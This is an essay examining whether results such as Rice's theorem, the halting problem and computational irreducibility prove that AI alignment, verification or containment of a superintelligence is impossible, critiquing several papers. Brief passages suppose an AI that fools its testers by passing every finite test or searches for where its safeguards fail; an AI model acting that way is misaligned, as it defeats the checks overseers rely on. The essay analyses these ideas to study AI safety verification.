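4. In general, therefore, the AI can't know what the world will do before the world does it.
5. To cancel the effects that the world has on its own machinery, the AI would need this kind of foresight. It therefore can't hold on to any goal that those effects work against, including the goal of keeping people alive.

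If this argument worked, it would prove that staying aligned takes more control than any system can have, which Petillo's summary does not prove.

Chaitin's theorem is sound, and simple counting shows why most programs are nearly incompressible. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string. Landry adds that nearly all practical programs are incompressible, which is doubtful because people write programs full of repeated patterns. Ordinary zip compression makes most source code several times smaller.

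The serious mistake is to infer how slow a prediction must be from how short a program can be. Chaitin's measure is the length of a program's text and, as Israeli and Goldenfeld note when they define it, doesn't take running time into account. A program that contains the results of a million coin flips and prints them can't be made much shorter, because coin flips have no pattern, but anyone can find the 500,000th result at once by looking it up. Rule 30's program, by contrast, fits on one line, yet there is no known quick way to compute its middle column. A proof about a program's length therefore doesn't establish anything about its running time.

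Landry could replace Chaitin's result with the theorem from the 1960s, which, unlike Chaitin's, is about running time. But that theorem shows only that some computations cannot be done faster, and Landry's argument works only if this is true of nearly all computations, or at least of those that determine whether people survive.

The word "most" is also a problem. *Prediction* (2010) discusses a similar claim, that most dynamical systems are unpredictable in this sense, and explains that "most" refers to a system picked at random from all possible systems. The laws of physics were not picked that way. They are the same everywhere, they can be written on a few pages, and each bit of matter responds mainly to what is next to it. A random program has none of these regularities, so we can learn little about rivers, soil or the atmosphere from facts about random programs.

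### Predictors inside the world they predict

Landry's point that the AI is part of the world it predicts has a rigorous version in a series of theorems by David Wolpert, then at NASA. The earliest are in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, which shows that nobody can build a computer that is certain to predict every physical system correctly before the event. The proof doesn't depend on chaos or quantum mechanics, and it would hold even for an infinitely fast computer.

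Wolpert (2007) illustrates this in *Physical limits of inference*. Suppose that the universe is deterministic and contains a computer that must display "yes" or "no" at noon. Let H be the set of states that the universe could be in the next day if the display reads "yes" at noon. The computer must answer whether the universe will be outside H the next day. If it displays "yes", the universe ends up inside H, so the answer is wrong. If it displays "no", the universe ends up outside H, and the answer is wrong again. It doesn't help to give the computer more time, or even to load the correct answer into it beforehand.

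Every predictor therefore has at least one question it can't be sure of answering correctly. Wolpert also proved that if two predictors can each be set up independently of the other, at most one can be certain of predicting the other. The same limits apply to control, because Wolpert's definition of control requires the device to know what it has brought about. No device can control itself in this sense, and no two independent devices can control each other.

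For Landry's purposes, the weakness of these theorems is that they concern guaranteed success on every possible question. The question about H is one that nobody would ask except to trip up the computer, because it is built out of the computer's own answer. Wolpert says that the limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, since people usually care about some particular set of questions. For any single question, the theory allows a device that always answers correctly. (This is a weak reassurance, because a "device" here is a mathematical object, and nothing shows that anyone could build it.)

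A prediction can affect what it predicts and still be correct. Wolpert criticises earlier writers for claiming otherwise, and points out that engineers already have methods that account for such effects. An AI that forecasts the temperature of its own data centre, for instance, can include the heat from computing the forecast.

Landry is right that no AI can infallibly predict a world that contains it. But keeping the air breathable doesn't require infallibility about everything, and Wolpert's theorems don't show that an AI would get questions about the air wrong.

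### Shortcuts for a blurred picture

An AI that can't compute every detail might still predict a simplified description of the world. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether this is possible for cellular automata by using coarse-graining, which means describing a system with fewer quantities than a full description needs.

Their method groups the cells into blocks of, say, three and gives each block a single new value. They then look for a simpler rule that acts directly on the blocks. Running the original rule for three steps and then converting the cells to blocks must give exactly the same result as converting them first and running the new rule for one step. This must hold for every possible starting row.

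They found such a description for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, the blocks follow Rule 128, under which solid regions shrink steadily from both ends. Under Rule 146, a run of three 1s can arise only from a run of five 1s in the row before, so solid runs lose two cells per step. If the longest run in the starting row has 300 cells, we can predict, without simulating the rest of the pattern, that no run of three or more will be left after 150 steps.

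Rule 146 looks irreducible, but nobody had proved that it was. In an earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a shortcut for Rule 110, the one rule with such a proof, but it predicts only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row. They later found a better example in a 14-state automaton that, like Rule 110, can run any program. One of its coarse descriptions has four states and never changes, because it tracks only three kinds of permanent structure. They had some freedom here, because they filled in parts of the automaton's table that its design had left blank.

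These results also bear on Landry's use of random programs. With blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld simplified about a third of the 256 rules. When they picked random rules with the same number of states as those blocks, the method worked about once in 16 million attempts. They suggest that the blocks are easier to simplify because a short local rule generates their behaviour. If physical laws resemble the short local rules more than the random ones, they should allow far more shortcuts than one would expect from counting all possible programs.

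There are two reasons for caution. First, every attempt to find a blurred description failed for 16 rules, including Rule 30. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they just needed more computing power, but they don't know. Second, the system determines which blurred descriptions work, and those might leave out the quantity an AI cares about.

The earlier letter gives an example of an irreducible system with a predictable part. Every cell of an automaton holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128, and neither affects the other. The whole system is irreducible, but the digits are easy to predict. If human survival depends on the equivalent of the digits, irreducibility elsewhere in the world doesn't stop an AI from predicting it. But if it depends on the equivalent of the letters, the AI has no shortcut for predicting whether humans will survive.

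### When is it easier to ask whether a quantity stays in range?

To survive, an AI may only need to know that one quantity, such as the amount of a poison in drinking water, stays within a certain range, without having even a rough picture of the whole system. This can be easy to know if something simple in the system's rules limits the quantity. For example, Rule 184 is a toy model of traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Traffic jams form and dissolve, but the number of cars on a circular road never changes, and we can know this without simulating the jams.

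Wolfram gives a less obvious case in *Towards a Theory of Bugs*. One of his automata is supposed to turn a block of n cells into a block of 2n, and along the way it produces a complicated pattern that might conceivably spread forever. But the pattern has a boundary on one side, and under the automaton's rule this boundary can only stay where it is or move inwards, so the pattern can never expand, whatever happens inside it.

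For other questions about ranges, no algorithm can find the answer in every case. In an automaton that can run any program, someone could arrange for the pattern to die out if and only if the program finishes. Asking whether the number of 1s ever falls to zero is then the same as asking whether the program ever stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program. A good track record doesn't settle such questions either. Wolfram describes a tiny program that seems to behave well until its input is 42, when it uses more and more memory and never stops.

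Some physical side effects have a limit that can be known in advance, and others don't. A factory that holds ten tonnes of chlorine can't leak more than that, however complicated the accident. But no such limit applies to an engineered microbe that escapes from the same factory, because it can multiply, and whether it spreads may depend on details nobody can work out in advance. Irreducibility is therefore a better argument against releasing things that copy themselves than against running machinery in general.

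### Does irreducibility make misalignment inevitable?

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Wolfram. It claims to prove that full alignment between AI and humans is mathematically impossible. It argues that any general AI must be able to run any program, that such systems are irreducible and undecidable, and that misalignment is therefore inevitable.

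The proof concerns whether an AI agent "converges", meaning its outputs settle into a stable pattern. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues imagine an agent that runs some program internally. If the program stops, the agent's answers settle, and if it never stops, the answers keep changing. The researchers correctly conclude that no one can always tell whether such agents converge, because anyone who could would also be able to tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

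The paper then extends the result from this specially built agent to "any LLM AI agent", and its conclusion depends on that step. The step doesn't follow, because the proof only shows that no single method works for every agent. Plenty of individual agents may still be easy to judge. For example, an agent that answers "yes" to everything obviously converges.

They then make a further leap, concluding from the same proof that steering an AI is impossible. If no algorithm can always tell whether agents are aligned, some aligned agents may lack a proof of their alignment, but they are still aligned. Convergence is also different from alignment, because an agent could settle permanently on terrible answers, while a good one might keep revising its answers as it learned more.

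None of this concerns physical side effects. The experiments in the paper are debates between chatbots on subjects such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, in which a human or another chatbot tries to change the participants' opinions. Openly available models changed their positions more than commercial ones did. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend a variety of competing AIs, so that none can dominate. That might help against an AI with bad goals, but ten competing AIs that each ran their own factories would produce ten sets of side effects.

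## What does Rice's theorem rule out, and what does it leave open?

Chaos and irreducibility limit prediction, but Rice's theorem seems to prove something stronger, that nobody can check whether an AI is safe. In March 2023, the podcast host Jim Rutt told Landry that the theorem seemed central to Landry's writing on AI and asked him to explain it plainly. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry compares an AI to a message from an alien civilisation. People would like to know whether the message will harm them before they read it, much as a virus scanner checks a document before anyone opens it. No algorithm can do this for every possible message, and Landry argues that the same is true of AIs.

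### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program and input. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

To see why, suppose someone had an algorithm H that always answered correctly. They could use it to write a program D, which takes the text of any program p and asks H whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops. Now give D its own text. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists. (Wolpert's computer with the yes-or-no display fails for the same reason.)

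In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Input-output behaviour means which output, if any, the program gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. "Never outputs the number 7" is such a property. "Has fewer than 100 lines" isn't, because it concerns the program's text, and an algorithm can check it by counting lines.

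Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof, which turns a checker for any such property into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Consider a program that never outputs anything, and suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" swapped.)
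2. Pick some program Q that has the property.
3. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, write a new program. Whatever input it receives, it first runs T on I and then does what Q would do with the input it received.
4. If T stops, the new program behaves exactly like Q, so it has the property. If T never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property.
5. A checker for the property would therefore reveal whether T stops, which no algorithm can do for every T and I.

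### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to harm. They imagined a program that first runs T on I and then carries out a routine that harms people. Running T is harmless by assumption, so the program harms people if and only if T stops. If an algorithm could tell, for every program and input, whether anyone would be harmed, it could therefore solve the halting problem. No such algorithm exists, and this part of the paper is correct.

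They then conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They define containment as blocking it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This step also requires assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people.

But an AI that can run any program doesn't have to do what the program instructs. It can simulate T without ever carrying out the harmful routine at the end, just as a chemist can read a recipe for poison without making any. The proof applies to an AI that would harm people whenever T stopped, which an aligned AI wouldn't do.

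Even without that problem, the theorem would not be enough to prove uncontainability. It shows that every checker fails on some program, but uncontainability requires one particular AI whose risk no method can bound.

Alfonseca and colleagues' example of the busy beaver shows the difference between solving a problem for programs of every size and solving it for one size. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before stopping. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unsettled. People believed these ran forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, which completed the answer for five-state programs. Programs with six states are much harder.

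Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate methods might leave only an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Such an error rate would be enough to contain an AI in Ellen's sense, which allows a bounded risk. They point out that nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people sensibly use their phones. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle this. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* goes through the same proof and recommends managing the risk instead of seeking complete control.

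### Is ten minutes too long to predict?

According to the rough transcript in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Rutt suggested that the theorem only rules out 100% certainty. Landry replied with a much stronger claim, that in the general case nobody can assert that an AI will be "even 10% aligned over even 10 minutes". Landry added that there is no approximation at all, not even a poor one.

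Rice's theorem doesn't imply this, because its proof depends on T possibly running forever. You can find out whether a program does something in its first 600 billion steps by running it for that many steps, which takes ten minutes on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Running it on a computer that isn't connected to anything it could damage addresses Landry's objection that anyone who runs the program has already taken the risk.

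What an AI does also depends on its inputs, but the number of possible inputs in ten minutes is finite. A camera that sends a million bits per second could deliver any of 2^600,000,000 recordings in that time. An algorithm could in principle try them all, so the question is decidable, although no computer could ever finish. The algorithm would also need a model of the world to tell which of the AI's outputs would hurt people.

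No time limit is needed if the computer's memory is finite, as all real memory is. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for every real computer, but for most the calculation would take impractically long.

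Rutt suggested sampling, for example by sending an AI a million questions and studying the answers. If it passes a million tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three situations per million.

Landry answered that an AI's outputs change its later inputs. For instance, people write articles about a chatbot's answers, and the next chatbot learns from those articles. After enough rounds, the situations the AI faces may look nothing like the ones it was tested in. This worry is reasonable over the next few centuries but has little bearing on the next ten minutes. It is also a claim about how the world responds to AI, and it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

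### Running only what carries a proof

People can't choose what an alien message contains, but they can choose which AI to build, so they don't need a checker that judges every possible program correctly. They could use one that approves only programs it can prove are safe and rejects the rest.

A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe program, and complete if it approves every safe one. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is sound, complete and certain to give an answer. It still allows sound checkers that reject some safe programs.

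*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) points out that compilers for many programming languages already work this way. A strict compiler rejects a program that tries to add a number to a word, even if the faulty line would never run. Programmers occasionally have to rewrite harmless code, but that type of error never occurs when their programs run.

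Some safe programs are very hard to prove safe. One example is a program that searches for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and releases poison gas if it finds any. It is harmless because Fermat's last theorem is true, but nobody could prove the theorem until the 1990s. Gumbau Mezquita notes that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some safe programs without a proof of safety. Still, nobody loses much by refusing to run the gas program.

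We would lose a lot if the rejected programs included every useful AI, as Alfonseca and colleagues think they would. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would use an unrestricted programming language and take the state of the world as input.

Tegmark and Omohundro are more optimistic in *Provably safe systems* (2023) because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A powerful AI could search for the proof, and people could write a checker of a few hundred lines to confirm it. They would have to understand only the checker and the specification, the statement of what the system must do. This would make proofs much easier to produce, but someone would still have to write a specification that captures safety.

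### What the proof of seL4 covers

The best evidence that large programs can have such proofs comes from ordinary software. seL4 is a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls each program's access to memory and hardware. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code always follow its specification. To their knowledge, no complete general-purpose kernel had such a proof before. The proof rules out whole classes of common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The seL4 developers later extended the proof to the machine code that the processor runs, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

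Proofs of this kind show that a condition holds when the computer starts and that every kernel operation preserves it, so it holds for as long as the computer runs. One such condition is that no program can write to another's private memory. These proofs don't require running the kernel on every possible input.

The kernel is also a counterexample to Alfonseca and colleagues' reasons for dismissing verification. C is an unrestricted language, and the kernel can host any program that fits in the computer's memory, including the one that runs T and then tries to do harm. A proof about the kernel was still possible because it enforces its access rules whatever the hosted program computes. Similarly, an AI that can carry out any computation might still have provable limits on its outputs.

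seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind these proofs. Users must trust about 340 lines of low-level code in the version for ARM processors. The hardware must behave as the formal model predicts, and nobody may tamper with it or run it outside its operating conditions. seL4's developers also warn that users may expect things of the kernel that the proofs don't cover.

The assumption that hardware is reliable can fail. In 2014 researchers showed that rapidly reading one row of a memory chip many thousands of times can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Reading memory is a legal operation, so a program can do this without violating a specification. The flipped bits are a physical side effect of correct computation, and a proof that assumes reliable memory doesn't cover them.

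### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AIs only from parts and operations that have proofs, and making sure that every AI eventually stops. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always takes a fixed number of steps, but an AI agent runs its network repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

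They also assume a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless default. It is then easy to prove that the finished system always satisfies the judge.

Melo and colleagues claim that a guarantee of halting makes safety decidable, but the inputs must also be limited. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program T for n steps, and do harm if T has stopped by then. The first program halts on every input, but it does harm for some n if and only if T eventually stops, so no algorithm can tell, for every T, whether it is safe. In their main example, Melo and colleagues do limit the inputs to L bits. Someone could then test all 2^L inputs, although they acknowledge that this would take far too long. They also acknowledge that being able to decide whether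 an AI is aligned doesn't make it aligned.

For physical side effects, nearly all of the difficulty lies in the judge. Deciding whether the command "open valve 3" is acceptable requires knowing what is behind the valve and what that substance does to people, soil and air. Melo and colleagues take the judge as given because they study whether an AI meets a specification that someone else has already got right.

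The physical harm a program causes can also continue after the program halts. A program that runs a factory might stop after a year, but any chlorofluorocarbons the factory had vented would go on destroying ozone for decades.

### Does safety survive self-modification?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem. An algorithm can check any one finite machine by going through all its states, but an AI that rewrites itself may turn into a different machine. A guarantee for such an AI would therefore have to cover every finite machine, and there is no general method for giving one, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can tell, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true of all finite structures.

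The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program T, there is a statement that describes a complete run of T, from start to stop, on a finite grid of time steps and memory cells. Some grid fits the description if and only if T stops. So if an algorithm could always tell whether a statement is true of all finite structures, it could tell whether "this is not a complete run of T" is true of all of them, and therefore whether T runs forever.

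To apply this to AI, Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the guarantee must cover machines of unlimited size. Any AI built on Earth has limited matter to work with, and the question is decidable for machines up to a fixed size, though trying every case would take far too long. Particular statements can also be proved without a general method. In the traffic model, Rule 184, a single short proof shows that the number of cars never changes on circular roads of any length.

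The paper's other main result is that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether a self-modification leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. The result assumes a fixed upgrade rule that turns each program into its successor, whose behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour. It also assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe both before and after the upgrade. The result then follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status is a non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

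Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe, so only an AI that has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee. This doesn't follow. In one of the paper's own examples, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the upgrade makes it run forever on every input except 0. No program is safe after this upgrade, so if you know a program is safe now, you know it won't stay safe. The general question was undecidable only because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe to begin with.

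Other upgrade rules preserve safety. Suppose an AI that controls a heater may rewrite any of its code except the final step, which limits the heater to five kilowatts. Every later version obeys the limit, even if the AI never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions avoid the theorem, and says they reduce the AI's capacity for self-improvement. An aligned AI would have a good reason to accept that reduction, though the theorem doesn't show how large it would be.

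Haider raises a more awkward problem for an AI that designs its own successors. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness. So an AI that acts only on what it can prove can't use its own axioms to show that a successor reasoning from them will prove only true statements. The AI would have to rely on limits that hold even if the successor reasons badly, such as the cap on the heater.

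Gumbau Mezquita also proves that for any scheme that tests finitely many inputs at each stage, there is a sequence of programs that passes every test and is never safe. Each program behaves well only on the inputs in the current test. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that such a sequence is unlikely to arise by accident. It would be a serious worry with an AI trying to fool its testers, but an aligned AI has no such aim.

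### Does it help to allow a few errors?

Even a decidable question may take too long to answer. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that checking whether an AI is safe is intractable even if people tolerate a small rate of error. The proof starts with a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. Yao constructs an AI that takes any combination of values as input and acts safely if the formula is true for that combination and unsafely otherwise. The AI is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2^m combinations.

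Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to verify, but most computer scientists believe no algorithm can quickly settle every case. Checking such an AI for perfect safety is therefore just as hard.

The version that allows for errors is much weaker than it sounds, because Yao proves hardness only for error tolerances below 1 in 2^m. If the AI fails on even one of its 2^m inputs, its error rate is at least 1 in 2^m, so these tolerances don't allow a single failure.

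Yao nevertheless applies the result to a tolerance of one in a billion. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, the proof covers this tolerance only if m is 29 or less. An AI with 29 binary inputs has about 540 million possible input combinations, and an ordinary computer can try them all. With 30 or more binary inputs, the proof doesn't cover the tolerance, and random testing becomes an option. If an AI passes three billion random tests, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a billion, however many possible input combinations there are.

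Yao replies that we can't rely on average behaviour because a capable AI searches for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This describes an AI whose goals conflict with ours, whereas an aligned AI would look for those situations in order to avoid them.

The paper's better point is that an error rate of one in a billion may be far too high. At that rate, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days. If each failure could kill everyone, keeping the risk below 1% per century would require an error rate of about 3 in 10¹⁵. Confirming that rate by random testing would take about 10¹⁵ tests without a failure. A million copies of the AI, each taking 1,000 tests a second, could finish in about 11 days, so the computing may be feasible. It would be much harder to make the tests resemble the real world closely enough to reveal a lethal side effect that nobody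 had thought of.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews many results of this kind. One is a proof that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which is about as hard as Yao's problem. Großmann doubts that anyone will find a general procedure for certifying alignment, but notes that these results concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to check.

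### From outputs to physical effects

All of these theorems concern programs, not the physical changes that the argument from side effects is about. Two programs can sort a list and produce the same output, even if one takes a thousand times as long and uses far more electricity. Rice's theorem covers only properties that both programs share, so it doesn't apply to the heat they give off. Whether a program runs forever, and so gives off heat forever, is undecidable in general. But a computer with a 500-watt power supply can't give off more than 500 watts for long, whatever program it runs.

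The effects of an output also depend on where the machine is. The same program's command "open valve 3" might water a field at one site and release chlorine at another. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this complication by including a routine that harms people by definition and assuming that running T can't hurt anyone. The second assumption sets aside the kind of side effect that concerns Ellen and Landry. To extend Alfonseca and colleagues' result to physical harm, someone would have to show that questions about a real machine's surroundings can also be undecidable, as they are for some idealised physical systems, at least in the absence of noise.

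Proofs of safety have the same problem. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a provably safe AI is feasible because a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. A proof can also leave out something that existing science could have explained. If a refrigerator from the 1930s had a modern control program and a flawless proof that it kept food at four degrees, its refrigerant would still destroy ozone when it leaked. Someone would have to study the chemistry of the stratosphere to discover that, because nothing in the program refers to it.

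## Which consequences stay predictable when the details do not?

Petillo contrasts a gas, whose pressure is easy to predict, with three orbiting bodies, whose paths are not, to ask how detailed an AI's model of the world has to be. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that this depends on feedback. Negative feedback shrinks a disturbance, so small errors cancel out, while positive feedback enlarges it, so small errors grow large.

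Petillo asks which of the two the world resembles, but a single system can contain both predictable and unpredictable quantities. If nothing outside disturbs three orbiting bodies, their centre of mass moves in a straight line at a constant speed forever, even if nobody can predict whether one of them will eventually escape. So the question needs a separate answer for each quantity that people's survival depends on.

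### When averages are stable

The pressure of a gas is predictable partly because of conservation laws. Collisions pass energy between molecules, but in an insulated tank they can't change the total, so the average energy per molecule stays fixed.

The number of molecules also matters. If N parts vary independently, their average varies only 1/√N as much as a single part does. A cubic metre of air has more than 10²⁵ molecules, so chance fluctuations change its average properties by less than one part in a trillion. These fluctuations average out because distant molecules hardly affect each other. If every pair of parts has a correlation of ρ, the average varies at least √ρ times as much as a single part, however many parts there are. Even a correlation of 0.01 leaves at least a tenth of the variation. An AI's machinery could easily be correlated in this way, since a million factories with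 the same control software might all make the same mistake on the same day.

Damping helps too, because it removes errors over time, as friction does for a pendulum.

Long-run statistics are also useful only if they stay the same. A casino can predict its yearly takings from roulette without predicting any single spin, unless someone tilts the wheel. Side effects on a planetary scale might similarly shift the long-run averages of physical systems. To forecast the consequences, an AI would need to know how its actions would change those averages.

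### Why climate forecasts outlast weather forecasts

Climate scientists have studied this kind of response for decades. Storms move heat around the planet but don't create any. Nearly all of the Earth's energy arrives as sunlight, and it leaves as reflected light and radiated heat. A warmer planet radiates more heat, which damps the warming. The simplest model of this is

C dT/dt = F − kT

Extra heating of F watts per square metre warms the planet until it loses that much extra heat. If the planet loses k more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, the final warming is F/k degrees. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so if k is 1.2, the planet eventually warms by about 3.1 °C. An error in the starting temperature shrinks over time t in proportion to e^(−kt/C), where C is the planet's capacity to store heat, whereas in a chaotic system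 the error would grow.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with the temperatures later recorded. Ten matched the record to within the margin of error, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

Much of the error came from wrong guesses about F, which depends on how much people emit. (An AI would know more about its own future emissions than a climate scientist knows about humanity's.) Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of extra heating, and 14 of the 17 passed this test. The second test also showed that several models from the 1970s got the temperatures about right partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. These models assumed that the planet warms immediately, with no delay from the oceans, which made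 them too sensitive. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the heating too small.

These results cover only the planet's average temperature, and the simple relation between heating and warming holds only if the heating changes slowly. k is also uncertain. If it is 0.8 instead of 1.2, doubled carbon dioxide causes 4.6 °C of warming instead of 3.1 °C. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, called the spread of these warming estimates in a recent generation of models excessive.

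Regional climate forecasts are weaker. The British project UKCP09 offered probabilities for details such as the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg, Bradley and colleagues doubt that anyone can use such detailed forecasts rationally, though they accept that people are warming the planet.

Tipping points are a more serious problem. If warming melts ice, the darker water underneath absorbs more sunlight and k gets smaller. If k fell below zero, the damping would become positive feedback and errors would grow. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) mention that some models predict a massive collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation as the planet warms, while others with similar ocean mixing don't. We can't learn much about which of these models is right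 from how well they predict average temperature.

### Averages that no algorithm can compute

Some systems don't even have computable averages. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) describes one in which a single particle bounces between mirrors. Almost every question about the particle's long-term behaviour is undecidable, even if its exact starting point is known.

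Ordinary chaos works differently. If the particle's position is written as a number with infinitely many digits, each step of a typical chaotic system shifts the digits one place to the left, so a digit that was once too small to matter eventually comes first. Predicting a thousand steps takes about a thousand digits, but anyone who has them only needs to look up the answer. Long-run averages are also easy to calculate, and Moore calls such systems "chaotic, but not complex".

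The mirrors in Moore's system also rewrite a few digits at each step, based on their values, and then shift the number left or right. A Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape, processes its data the same way. The particle can therefore run any program, and it reaches a certain region only if the program stops, which no general method can determine. The average rate at which errors grow is also impossible to compute in general. Moore thought that three orbiting bodies might plausibly be this complex.

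Mathematicians have since found similar behaviour in idealised fluids, including viscous ones (*Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, 2025). Quanta Magazine's *'Next-Level' Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) points out that such systems all rely on something infinite, such as a position with endless digits. Wolpert told the magazine that the results are profound but have no implications for humans. Moore called it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite, and scientists do model the ocean as a continuous fluid.

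Such behaviour may also be rare. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) studies the rule that turns x into ax(1 − x), a standard example of chaos. The system can run any program for some values of a, but for almost every value an algorithm can answer the corresponding questions quickly.

### What a little noise changes

In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) showed that random noise can make long-run statistics computable. Randomly jostling Moore's particle by a millionth of its range at every step destroys the information beyond roughly the sixth digit, so the particle can store about six digits instead of an endless tape.

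Their first theorem requires the following conditions:

- A finite list of numbers describes the state of the system, and these numbers stay within fixed limits.
- The rule that takes the system from one step to the next is known, computable and unchanging.
- After each step, a random nudge moves the state to somewhere within a fixed distance ε, with every point in that range equally likely. (Some other smooth distributions also work.)

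Then, for almost every noise level ε, an algorithm can calculate the system's long-run statistics to any desired accuracy. If there is only one possible long-run pattern and the rule itself is quick to compute, the time needed grows as a fixed power of the accuracy. With bell-shaped noise and another technical condition, it grows only as a power of the number of digits of accuracy. Noise can therefore make the long-run statistics easier to calculate, even though it makes the system's state on a given day harder to forecast.

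Even a computable answer may be impractical to compute. If a forecaster divides each of a million variables into ten ranges, there are 10^1,000,000 combinations to consider. According to *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026), the question of which states a noise-tolerant system can reach is decidable but may take exponentially long to answer. The type of noise also matters. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) reports that systems can still carry out complex computations under definitions in which the noise shrinks towards zero.

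Braverman and colleagues conjecture that noise has this effect on every system that a finite list of numbers can describe. They mention one exception to the general pattern, a computer with unlimited storage that corrects its errors and keeps adding memory. An AI that never stopped building computers would resemble such a computer more than a lake or a forest does, although the AI's memory would still be finite at any time.

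For physical side effects, the hardest condition to meet is knowing the rule. The theorem doesn't help a forecaster whose version of the rule leaves out something important.

### A correct model of the wrong things

In a comment on Petillo's post, Landry makes the most serious objection to relying on averages, which is that a correct model may be the wrong one for the situation. Another reader had argued that engineers already run complicated systems with very few failures. Landry replied with the example of a Boeing 737 Max that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024, after two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. Perhaps a text message distracted a worker, who forgot the bolts, and an inspector having a bad day didn't notice. Boeing's equations for the forces on a bolted door could be perfect, but they wouldn't describe a door without bolts.

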